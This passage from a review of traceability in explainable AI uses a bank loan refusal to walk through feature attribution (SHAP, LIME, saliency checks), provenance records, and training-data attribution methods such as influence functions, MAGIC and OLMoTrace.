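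Some of the suggestions cover part of traceability. A designer might tell users what data the system had when it produced its output, or give them access to the raw data. A loan officer could then check the letter's figures, but not how the forest got from them to 31 percent. Jung and colleagues say only that such information "might be valuable" to present.

In the article, "traceable" describes only the reviewers' own method, and the description is fair. Their map links each of the 64 recommendations to the extracts behind it and to the source articles. It also marks whether an article gave the advice or the reviewers deduced it. Of the 240, the reviewers deduced 153, the articles stated 79, and the remaining eight are general frameworks. So when the bank's designers read that "the literature recommends" something, it may well be a reviewer's inference from an article that made no such recommendation.

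Most of the 64 recommendations also rest on few articles, with 69 percent supported by three or fewer and more than half by only one or two. Jung and colleagues warn that even a high article count reflects how much interest a subject has attracted, not how good the evidence is. They say the recommendations in general still lack proof of efficacy.

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews 146 papers, selected from 7,084 search results using criteria that called for a study with users. It identifies six core principles: user-centred design, interactivity and control, transparency and trust, multi-level visualisations, contextual information, and personalisation. Traceability is not one of them, although the advice under transparency includes that explanations of readable models should faithfully represent how the model works.

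Cappuccio and colleagues counted 33 papers that assessed trust and 30 that assessed understandability, but only eight that assessed transparency. Traceability is not among the 14 most common measures. They also describe a study of 28 explanation interfaces, which found that tools for "why" and "what if" questions were common. Tools for questions about how a system works or about its inputs were scarce, and anyone trying to trace the bank's sentence would need those.

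None of this is evidence against traceability. Jung and colleagues excluded articles on the legal, ethical and philosophical aspects of explanation, where one would expect arguments from accountability. Their search terms included no word for traceability, and neither did those of Cappuccio and colleagues or Kuznietsov and colleagues. All three searches would therefore have missed studies of audit trails or data records that never mention explanation.

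| Review | Material reviewed | Sense of traceability | Strength of the claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronge and colleagues | Selected methods and a history from the 1940s | Assigning a result to parts of the model or the input | One of three principles behind current methods | Argument from examples |
| Kuznietsov and colleagues | 84 publications on self-driving cars | A causal chain that an outside auditor can follow | A means to accountability, which they call essential | Reasoning from general requirements for trustworthy AI |
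| Schneider | Narrative selection of work on generative AI | Records of data, processes and suppliers, and outputs that users can check | Two of eight new or emerging requirements | Argument from errors, supply chains and legal risk |
| Meske and colleagues | Selected theory, six nursing staff, six AI experts | Claims that lead back to a model's decision logic or to sources | Simplification must not sacrifice it | Conceptual argument and one expert's remark |
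| Jung and colleagues | 47 articles, 240 recommendations | Used only of their own method, with access to raw data as a related suggestion | Raw data might be worth offering | Collected advice, much of it deduced, without proof of efficacy |
| Cappuccio and colleagues | 146 papers | Not among the six principles | No claim | Design guidelines and counts of what user studies measured |

### How far the reviews support "essential"

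The reviews make a good case that traceability is essential when someone has to examine or contest the reasons given for a decision. For everyday use of a system, they support it only as a sensible recommendation.

The reviews don't establish that traceability is a common recommendation. Ronge et al., Schneider, and Meske et al. argue for it themselves but don't count how many papers recommend it. The reviewers who collected advice from the literature report related suggestions, such as access to raw data, but could not say whether following the advice helps anyone.

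The argument from accountability rests on the auditor's task, not on such counts or on surveys of users. An auditor who must judge whether debt was the real reason for a refusal needs some way to trace the letter back to what the forest did, however well the letter reads. Meske and colleagues' rule that simplification may drop reasons but not invent them is similarly independent of what users prefer, because a bank that broke it would be misinforming its applicants even if they all liked the letters.

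Trace links might help a loan officer who uses the system all day catch a wrong figure. But Jung and colleagues warn that users may have little time for explanations and may look at them less as the weeks go by, so the officer might not open the links. Researchers could test this with a controlled experiment, a method already used in the field: Cappuccio and colleagues counted 53 among the studies they reviewed. Researchers could alter some of the debt figures in a set of letters so that they no longer match the credit files, give the letters to two groups of officers, one with links and one without, and count how many errors each group catches.

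## Tracing an explanation to the inputs of a case

The applicant can confirm the two figures behind "your income is low relative to your existing debt", but not that those figures pushed the forest's estimate above the limit. Feature attribution is the usual way to connect the figures to the estimate. It gives each input a share of the responsibility for the estimate, so "debt counted most" means that debt has the largest share. But each share depends on several choices, which refusal letters seldom mention.

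### Dividing a refusal between income and debt

The best-known attribution method is SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the earnings are the gap between the model's average output and its output for this applicant. The inputs become known one at a time, and each is credited with the change it causes in the expected output. An input's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders.

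Twenty inputs are too many to work through by hand, so suppose the bank also has a small model that uses only income and debt and returns a probability of approval. Half of the applicants have a low income, half have heavy debt, and the two are unrelated.

| | Light debt | Heavy debt |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Low income | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The applicant has a low income and heavy debt. With neither figure known, the expected output is the average of all four cells, 0.60. With only income known, it is the average of the bottom row, 0.50. With only debt known, it is the average of the right-hand column, 0.40. With both known, it is 0.20.

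If income comes first, it lowers the expected output by 0.10, and debt then lowers it by another 0.30. If debt comes first, each of them lowers it by 0.20. Averaging over the two orders gives:

income: (−0.10 − 0.20) ÷ 2 = −0.15

debt: (−0.20 − 0.30) ÷ 2 = −0.25

The two values add up to −0.40, which is the whole fall from 0.60 to 0.20. Debt accounts for the larger share, so the bank can write that debt counted most.

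For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, which is one half for each set in the example. The second is the change in expected output when i is added to S. With twenty inputs, v has about a million values, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample of sets or, for decision trees, use the trees' structure to compute it faster.

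Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, a missing input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not decrease if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much to every combination of the other inputs. This is a good argument for dividing the fall this way, but it doesn't settle what v should be, and most of the problems come from that choice.

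### What the number depends on

The 0.60 at the start of the calculation is the average over all applicants. The bank could instead compare the applicant with one it would probably approve, say somebody with the same heavy debt but a normal income. That person's probability is also 0.60. Replacing that person's income with the applicant's lowers the probability to 0.20, while replacing the debt changes nothing because the debts are the same. Income now contributes −0.40 and debt contributes zero.

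The model, the applicant and the total fall are the same as before, but the main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to income.

Correlated inputs require another choice. Suppose a different model uses only the number of recent credit inquiries, approving applicants with probability 0.20 if they have many and 0.80 if they have few. Half of the applicants have many inquiries, so the average approval probability is 0.50. The bank also records debt, which this model ignores, and four out of five heavily indebted applicants have many inquiries. What should v be for an applicant with heavy debt and many inquiries when only the debt is known?

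Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the two usual answers:

- The conditional value, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages over people who share the known figures. Among heavily indebted applicants the average is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.32, so debt appears to have lowered the output. It gets −0.09 and inquiries get −0.21.
- The interventional value, E[f(x_S, X′)], fills in the unknown inputs from the whole population, whatever the known figures are. Knowing the debt then leaves the average at 0.50. Debt gets zero and inquiries get the whole −0.30.

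The conditional version attributes the decision to an input that the model never used, so a letter based on it would fail the test of faithfulness. The interventional version avoids this, but it runs the model on combinations of inputs that rarely occur, and the training data give little reason to rely on the model's output for them. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, then offered independence as an assumption to simplify the computation.

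Sarpong and Commey find five such choices across different kinds of attribution method and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A reader who follows a link from the bank's letter to "debt: −0.25" would need at least the comparison group and the treatment of unknown inputs to know what the number means.

### LIME, heatmaps and counterfactuals

LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The explanation "debt counted most" therefore traces back to a slope in this substitute formula, which holds only near this applicant. The alterations are random, so a second run can produce a different slope. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a 2026 comparison of SHAP and LIME, found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5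 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

Heatmaps often come from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes with a tiny change in one input. A program can compute it for every pixel of a scan and colour the pixels accordingly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the real one. Grad-CAM takes them at a late layer of the network, so it marks broader regions. All of these methods link a diagnosis to places in the image, but they don't show what the network detected there.

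Gradients are no use for the bank's forest of decision trees because its output changes in steps. One more dollar of debt almost always leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

A counterfactual is a changed version of the case that would have reversed the decision, ideally the closest such version. For example, a refused applicant might be told, "With debts of 20,000 dollars, you would have got the loan." This links the refusal to an imaginary applicant, and the developer can confirm it by running the model once. The applicant may also infer that any smaller debt would have been approved. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that programs searching for a nearby approved case may not find the nearest one, and that a complicated model may decide the cases around it differently. A decision forest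 could approve the applicant at 20,000 dollars and refuse again at 19,500.

### Following a path and assigning blame

Ronge and colleagues distinguish traceability from blaming, and note that methods like LIME don't trace any path from input to output. Instead, these methods change the inputs and assign blame to those that shift the result. Layer-wise relevance propagation does some tracing and some blaming. It passes responsibility back from a neural network's output, layer by layer, to the inputs. But it displays only the end of that path, as a heatmap, so the reader can't see the steps in between.

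We can see what gets lost by comparing the small model with one at another bank whose applicants have the same mix of incomes and debts.

| Applicant | The bank's model | The rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income, light debt | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Low income, light debt | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Normal income, heavy debt | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Low income, heavy debt | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both models give the applicant in the last row the same Shapley values, −0.15 for income and −0.25 for debt. But in the bank's model, a low income lowers the output only if the applicant also has heavy debt, while in the rival's it lowers the output by 0.30 whatever the debt. A record of the computation would reveal this difference, which cannot be recovered from the Shapley values alone.

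If the applicant had a normal income and the same debt, the bank's model would have returned 0.60, which is 0.40 higher than its actual output. So −0.15 isn't the amount by which the low income lowered the model's output, either.

An attribution is therefore a weaker trace than a record of the computation, though far more readable than the forest's log.

### Testing whether a heatmap depends on the model

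Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test of faithfulness. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

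Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, so someone judging by eye would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

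Later work has shown that the test is less decisive than it looks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that heatmaps containing no information can score very well. It also showed that a partly randomised network keeps much of its earlier activity, so even a faithful heatmap should change only partly.

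The test is still useful as a warning. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a system that detects disease in photographs of leaves. A correlation near zero between the heatmaps from before and after randomisation would mean that they depended on what the network had learned. When only the final classifier was randomised, the correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad had been better at pointing to the diseased spots, but much of its heatmap came from the structure of the photograph, so it could mark the right place for reasons that had little to do with the network's decision.

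### When methods disagree

If SHAP attributes a decision to debt and LIME attributes it to income, the loan officer has to decide which to put in the letter. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. *XALIGN* (2026), whose examples include German credit data, found that two versions of SHAP and LIME sometimes differ even on whether a value raises or lowers the output.

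Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being in error. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreements mainly to how methods treat inputs that act in combination and inputs that are correlated. Both sources appeared in the loan examples, where every calculation was correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which method is right is usually the wrong question, because each is right by its own assumptions. But the applicant reads "debt counted most" as a plain statement about the decision. The bank has to say which meaning it intends before anyone can check the statement.

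Testing the methods against the model doesn't always show which one is right either. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested explanation methods on models that plan vehicle routes. It changed the input that each method ranked highest and counted how often the model's choice changed. The rates for three gradient-based methods were within 0.02 of one another, even though the methods highlighted different kinds of input.

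Agreement between explanation methods gives some reassurance, but the methods can share a mistake, so a better check is to test them on cases where the right answer is known in advance. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) created such cases for tables, images and time series in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. For tables, they trained a neural network on about four million invented records with three inputs each. They defined an input's true importance as the change in output when that input fell by one small step. Plain gradients scored 0.98 on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, LIME scored 0.56, and a sampling version of SHAP scored 0.60.

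The gradient's high score is less impressive than it looks, because the test measures how the output changes after one small step, which is nearly the definition of a gradient. SHAP scored low partly because it measures distance from a baseline instead. The image results are harder to explain this way. That test removed whole parts, such as the wings, from silhouettes of birds, and no method scored above 0.38. On time series, the best score was 0.52, and SHAP scored only 0.007.

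*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tables, also found that no method was best under all conditions. It warns against choosing a method by reputation, because people may rely on a plausible but inaccurate explanation to contest a decision.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Some of these problems follow from what an attribution is, so better methods won't remove them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered a user who wants to know how the model would behave if one input changed, for example whether a higher income would help. They studied methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that meet two conditions. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and if the model is a sum of separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. They proved that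 for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of using such attributions to answer the user's question is reliably better than guessing.

In a model with a single input, the input's Shapley value is the model's output minus its average output. Suppose a model predicts a 0.70 probability of approval at an income of 30,000 dollars, and its average prediction is 0.60. Income then gets a Shapley value of +0.10, whether the probability rises or falls at 31,000 dollars.

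Günther and colleagues reached a similar result with a different approach. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone would allow. Exact SHAP values are uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, and collecting more of them doesn't help an auditor who has no access to the model. SHAP values are informative for trees of limited depth if the reader knows the limit.

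The bank could reply that its forest is limited, since 400 trees of ten questions each are equivalent to one tree at most 4,000 questions deep. Formally, that limit is enough, but the proof relies on samples of about 2^4000 cases, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The negative result is also a worst case, since it concerns what a reader can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be a useful heuristic for finding bugs. For example, a developer who sees an absurdly high value for the applicant's postcode knows where to look for a bug.

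Retraining can also change how inputs rank by their overall importance to a model, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When two inputs carry much the same information, two training runs on the same data can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. A ranking can then stay the same across runs only by misreporting one of the models or declaring a tie. In their lending example, income and the debt-to-income ratio each come first in about half of 20 training runs. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets.

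The bank's letter can still be true despite the theorem, because an attribution can be faithful to the particular model that scored the applicant. The bank's choice of model may also reduce the problem, since correlated inputs distort importance less in random forests than in boosted trees, which build each tree to correct the ones before it. But after the next retraining, the applicant may get a different main reason even if their finances haven't changed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models. The average is more stable, but unless the bank scores applicants with all of them, it no longer traces back to the model that refused this applicant. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds that models of different types can make the same predictions but have different SHAP values, so two banks that would refuse the same people might give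 them different reasons.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If the applicant wants to know whether less debt would have helped, the developer can lower the debt in steps of 1,000 dollars, keep the other inputs fixed, and record the results. Twenty-four runs would take the debt down to zero. The letter could then link its sentence to a short table of debts and estimated risks that the applicant could read and an auditor with access to the forest could reproduce. The table would answer only the question about debt. To compare debt with every other input, alone and in combination, the developer would again have to evaluate about a million sets of inputs.

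## Tracing an explanation to data records and training data

An applicant who accepts that debt counted most can still ask where the bank got the figure of 24,000 dollars, and which past loans led the model to treat that much debt as a risk. The bank can trace the figure to its source if someone kept records. But developers can only estimate what each past loan contributed, because training merges all the loans into a single model.

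### A graph from the letter to the credit file

Provenance is a record of where data came from, what happened to it, when, and who was responsible. PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard model for such records, has three basic types. Entities are things, such as a credit report, a score or a letter. Activities are processes that use some entities and generate others, such as running the forest on an application. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. Relations connect the three, running from a result back to its origins.

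For the refusal letter, the bank could keep this small graph:

| Item | PROV relation | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter | wasGeneratedBy | Letter writing |
| Letter writing | used | Score of 31 percent, limit of 25 percent, credit report |
| Score of 31 percent | wasGeneratedBy | Scoring run of 3 March |
| Scoring run of 3 March | used | Application form, credit report, model version 7 |
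| Scoring run of 3 March | wasAssociatedWith | The bank's lending department |
| Credit report | wasDerivedFrom | Lenders' entries in the credit file |
| Credit report | wasAttributedTo | The credit bureau |
| Model version 7 | wasGeneratedBy | Training run in January |
| Training run in January | used | 200,000 past loans |

A program finds the origin of the debt figure by starting at the letter and following the relations to the score, the scoring run, the credit report and the lenders' entries. Relations can also include details, such as when the scoring run used the report.

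The graph links every input to the score in the same way, whether the input decided the case or made no difference. The bank therefore still needs reruns or feature attribution to find out whether the debt figure mattered.

### Turning records into sentences

Few applicants would want to read the graph itself. In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) describe how to generate explanations from the graph. They argue that a model is usually one part of a longer process, and that methods such as SHAP leave out what happens before and after the model runs.

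In Explainability-by-Design, experts first list the explanations that the law or the business requires, with a sample text for each. An engineer then writes provenance templates with blanks for details such as the record and its provider. Whenever the system makes a decision, it sends the values for these blanks to a separate explanation service, which stores them and builds the full provenance graph only when needed.

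The engineer also writes queries that start from a decision and collect items such as every credit record from which the decision derives. Each sentence has a grammatical plan with slots for query results. Once the engineer has loaded all this into the service and tested it, the service can produce sentences such as "Your credit score was impacted by your salary", with the salary record's number in brackets. The number can be a hyperlink, which makes it a full trace link. With a different setting, the same plan produces sentences for bank staff that refer to "the borrower".

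Huynh and colleagues chose a fixed grammar over a language model because these explanations must not mislead anyone. Their example still claims a little too much when it uses the word "impacted". The query finds records that went into the decision, so it would also return a record that had no effect on the score. The query would support the wording "we took your salary into account".

Huynh and colleagues tried the method on credit card applications, with a credit referencing agency, and on the allocation of school places, with a local education authority in the UK. They could not use real personal data, so they simulated both decision processes with fictitious applicants.

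| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Required explanations | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Estimated work in person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

They consider the school figures more typical, because the credit card work included building part of the explanation service. Two hours per sentence is little work for a bank that sends thousands of letters, since the engineer writes each sentence plan once rather than for every applicant.

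I expect a bank would need longer. Three of the researchers did the engineering themselves, and they estimated the hours from the dates of their first and last saved changes and the share of time each spent on the project. Their estimate also leaves out connecting the service to a live decision system, which could take considerable work in a bank with old software. In interviews, eight people from the credit agency and four from a school admissions team were overwhelmingly positive about the explanations, but no applicants or parents were interviewed.

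### Wrong, overwritten and missing records

If the credit file still lists a repaid loan of 6,000 dollars, the graph will link the letter to a debt of 24,000 dollars instead of the correct 18,000, but it will also lead the applicant to the entry that needs correcting. The bank can then rerun model version 7 with the correct figure to see whether the refusal would stand, and follow the relations in the other direction to find any other decisions that used the same entry.

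If the bureau corrects the entry by typing 18,000 over the old number, an applicant who opens the link in April will find a figure that contradicts the letter, and may conclude that the bank misread the file. An auditor could no longer confirm what the forest received in March. The usual remedy is to treat the corrected entry as a new entity derived from the old one, and to keep both. Old versions of the model need to be kept too, because if the bank retrains the forest in June and deletes version 7, the link from the score will lead only to a name. Logging values at the moment of decision, as the explanation service does, preserves the debt figure, but only if the bank logs the number itself and not a pointer to a file that may change.

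Missing records are harder to deal with because nobody may notice them. While writing their sentences, Huynh and colleagues sometimes found that the provenance lacked data a sentence needed, and they had to revise the templates to capture it. A revised template helps with future decisions, but it can't recover a value that the system never logged. If a loan officer changed the applicant's income by hand after a telephone call, and the templates have no place for such changes, the graph will connect the score to the application form without the call, and a reader won't be able to tell from the graph that anything is missing.

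### Estimating what one past loan contributed

The last row of the bank's graph points to 200,000 past loans. The link is accurate but the same for every applicant. Training-data attribution tries to narrow this down by estimating which training examples shaped a particular output.

The most direct approach is to remove one past loan, retrain the model and see how the applicant's estimate changes. A bank could do this with its forest for one suspicious loan, or for all the loans from one branch, as long as it kept the random choices in training the same. To rank all 200,000 loans, it would have to retrain the forest 200,000 times. For a large language model, even one full retraining costs too much for most organisations.

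Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, proposed estimating the result without retraining. They borrowed influence functions from statistics, where researchers used them to study how an estimate shifts when one data point gets slightly more weight. The influence of a training example z on the model's loss for a test case is

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

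- θ̂ stands for the parameters that training arrived at.
- L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is about an example.
- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of that loss. It shows how the loss on the past loan would change if the parameters moved a little, and so in which direction that loan pulls them.
- ∇L(z_test, θ̂) is the same for the case that needs explaining.
- H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss over all the training data. Its inverse, H⁻¹, allows for how firmly the other loans hold the parameters in place.

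Removing one of n training examples amounts to lowering its weight by 1 ÷ n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I ÷ n. The bank can't calculate a loss for a refused applicant, because that person never had a loan to repay. It can use the applicant's estimated chance of default instead, because the same reasoning works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

A very small model shows how the prediction differs from real retraining. Suppose a bank gives everyone the same estimate, θ, and chooses it to minimise the squared error on ten past loans. Three borrowers defaulted, which counts as 1, and seven repaid, which counts as 0, so θ is 0.30. For a defaulted loan, the loss (θ − 1)² has a gradient of −1.4, and the curvature is 2. The predicted effect of removing that loan is

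(1 ÷ 10) × (−1.4 ÷ 2) = −0.07

This would lower the estimate to 0.23. Retraining on the nine remaining loans gives 2 ÷ 9, or about 0.22. The formula is slightly off because it uses the effect of a tiny change in a loan's weight to estimate the effect of removing the loan completely. The gap shrinks as the number of loans grows.

Koh and Liang found that predicted changes closely matched actual changes for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. They also showed that influence is different from resemblance. In a model that distinguished 1s from 7s, many training images of a 7 lowered the model's confidence on a particular test image of a 7. A bank that looked up the past borrowers most like the applicant could therefore miss the ones that influenced the model's output, or get the direction of their effect wrong.

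The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and that the parameters are exactly at its minimum. The one-input logistic formula meets these assumptions, but the forest does not, because its structure doesn't change smoothly. Neural networks usually don't meet them either. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that a network's loss often has flat or downward-curving directions and that developers rarely train networks all the way to a minimum. The usual mathematical fixes make the derived formula computable, but the quantity it then estimates is not quite the effect of leaving an example out.

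Even a perfect leave-one-out estimate can mislead. If 500 heavily indebted borrowers defaulted, removing any one of them would hardly change the applicant's score, so each would have a tiny influence. But together they may be the whole reason the model associates high debt with default.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

Training the same language model twice on the same data can give different results, for example if the data is in a different order. Most methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average without certain data. The method in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead predicts how one specific model would have behaved without that data if its training had otherwise been identical. This second prediction is more relevant to a refused applicant, whose application was assessed using a specific model.

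MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through every training step. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the model without each subset, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put all the results in the right order and 0 if they do no better than chance. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, they removed 1 percent of the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. MAGIC scored 0.97, while the older methods they tested did no better than chance.

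Achieving this accuracy takes three to five times as much compute for each traced output as training the model, and the predictions get worse as the share of removed data grows. Methods that need less compute work from one or a few saved versions of the model and simplify the Hessian. EK-FAC and TrackStar use a single version, and SOURCE uses several.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) compared all four methods on GPT-2, a small and old language model, using 400 retrained copies. In a different test, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) gave three models brief extra training on 512 passages, then repeated it 50 times, leaving out one of the passages each time.

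| Study | Model | What they removed | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B | Random 1 percent of the data | MAGIC 0.97 |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2 | Random subsets | MAGIC 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26, TrackStar 0.18 |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2 | One passage at a time | 0.52 to 0.85, depending on the method |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | One passage at a time | 0.28 to 0.64 |
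| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B | One passage at a time | 0.30 to 0.63 |

The rows are not directly comparable. EK-FAC, for instance, scores 0.26 on GPT-2 in one study and up to 0.70 in the other, where training lasted only 16 steps. In the second study, the best score is lower for the larger models than for GPT-2, partly because the two most accurate methods ran out of memory on a processor with 183 gigabytes. A correlation of 0.63 means, very roughly, that a method puts seven out of ten pairs of passages in the right order. That is accurate enough to decide which passages to check first, but not to conclude that a particular document caused a particular answer.

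Attribution can still find groups of influential material. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters partly on texts related to biosecurity, then removed the 10 percent of words and word fragments that the attribution method MAGIC rated most important for its performance on biosecurity questions. After retraining, the model's loss on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 percent. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effect of removing or reweighting a language model's training data.

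The order of the training data also affects the answer. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which traces the influence of Wikipedia edits, points out that a document's MAGIC score depends on when the document appeared in training, and that a single run can contain noise that the usual checks don't reveal. This isn't a problem when the question is about one model whose training history is known. But finding out what models tend to learn from a document would require averaging over several runs.

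*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attribution is also harder when many documents contain the same fact. The researchers taught a language model invented functions that always return a fixed value, so only their own documents could have been the source. The TRAK method ranked the right document first about 90 percent of the time when each fact had one document, but when each fact had 50, it placed fewer than 10 percent of them in the top 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45 on the same measure. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

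Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging scores over the whole document, which obscured the few words that contained the evidence for a fact. When they counted only the highest-scoring words and changed the loss so that confidently predicted words kept their weight, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The new loss also helped with real facts. Removing the documents that the improved EK-FAC ranked highest, then retraining, lowered the model's factual accuracy by 46 percent, compared with 30 percent for the standard version. But the improved method also requires choosing how many words to count, and outside a laboratory nobody has the right answers to tune that number against.

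### Matching text with OLMoTrace

Searching the training text for passages that match the output is much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which has published their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

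OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text. It keeps the long and unusual ones, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens. The search is fast because Ai2 has sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so the program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

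A user who reads that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can click on the sentence and see web pages that contain the same words. The match is certain, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

Suppose the bank's chatbot writes that an income is "low relative to your existing debt", and OLMoTrace finds the phrase on a page of consumer advice. The model may have learned to combine those words from thousands of other pages, in which case it would have written the same sentence without this page. The page may also discuss a different kind of loan. A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from this page, but only a removal experiment, or a good estimate of its result, can show that it did.

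A training text can also influence an output without matching it, since a model may learn a fact from the text and express it in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a simple case from programming, in which renaming the variables in a piece of code interrupts the matching text at every new name. OLMoTrace still did well on fragments of seven tokens, which often contain no renamed variable. In fragments longer than 15 tokens, it found only short, common pieces, and the true source no longer ranked first.

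Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared tracing a fact to passages that state it with tracing a model's prediction to passages that influence it, using models with up to eight billion parameters. An ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar, their influence method, at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the prediction. They measured this change by training the finished model for one more step on a passage and checking whether the right answer became more probable. This test shows what a passage can add at the end of training, not what the model would lack without it. As models grew and saw more data, the passages that influenced a prediction corresponded more closely to those that stated the fact.

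In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the influential sentences often looked like poor evidence. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one half. They examined 261 facts that only the first model had learned. Of the ten sentences that one influence method ranked highest for each fact, 19 percent mentioned both halves and 66 percent mentioned only one.

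Some of those single mentions may have helped, since a model that often sees "Paris" is more likely to answer "Paris". Others probably ranked high because they were short. The method adjusts for length in a way that favours very short texts, which is why fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." scored well. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unwarranted blame or unfair payments to the owners of training data. Their models were small, so the percentages may differ for current models.

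### What closed training data prevents

If a company keeps its training data secret, no one outside the company can use either approach. OLMoTrace needs the complete training text, and influence methods need the individual training examples and the model's parameters. If the bank's chatbot runs on such a model, the bank can't tell whether an answer about debt came from a regulator's website, an old forum post or neither. It can ask the provider but can't check the reply.

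Publishing the parameters alone helps only a little. Quirke and colleagues point out that MAGIC and SOURCE also need versions of the model saved during training, which the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen have not released. A bank that fine-tunes Llama on its own lending policy could save versions during fine-tuning and trace an answer to a paragraph of the policy, but not to anything the model learned earlier.

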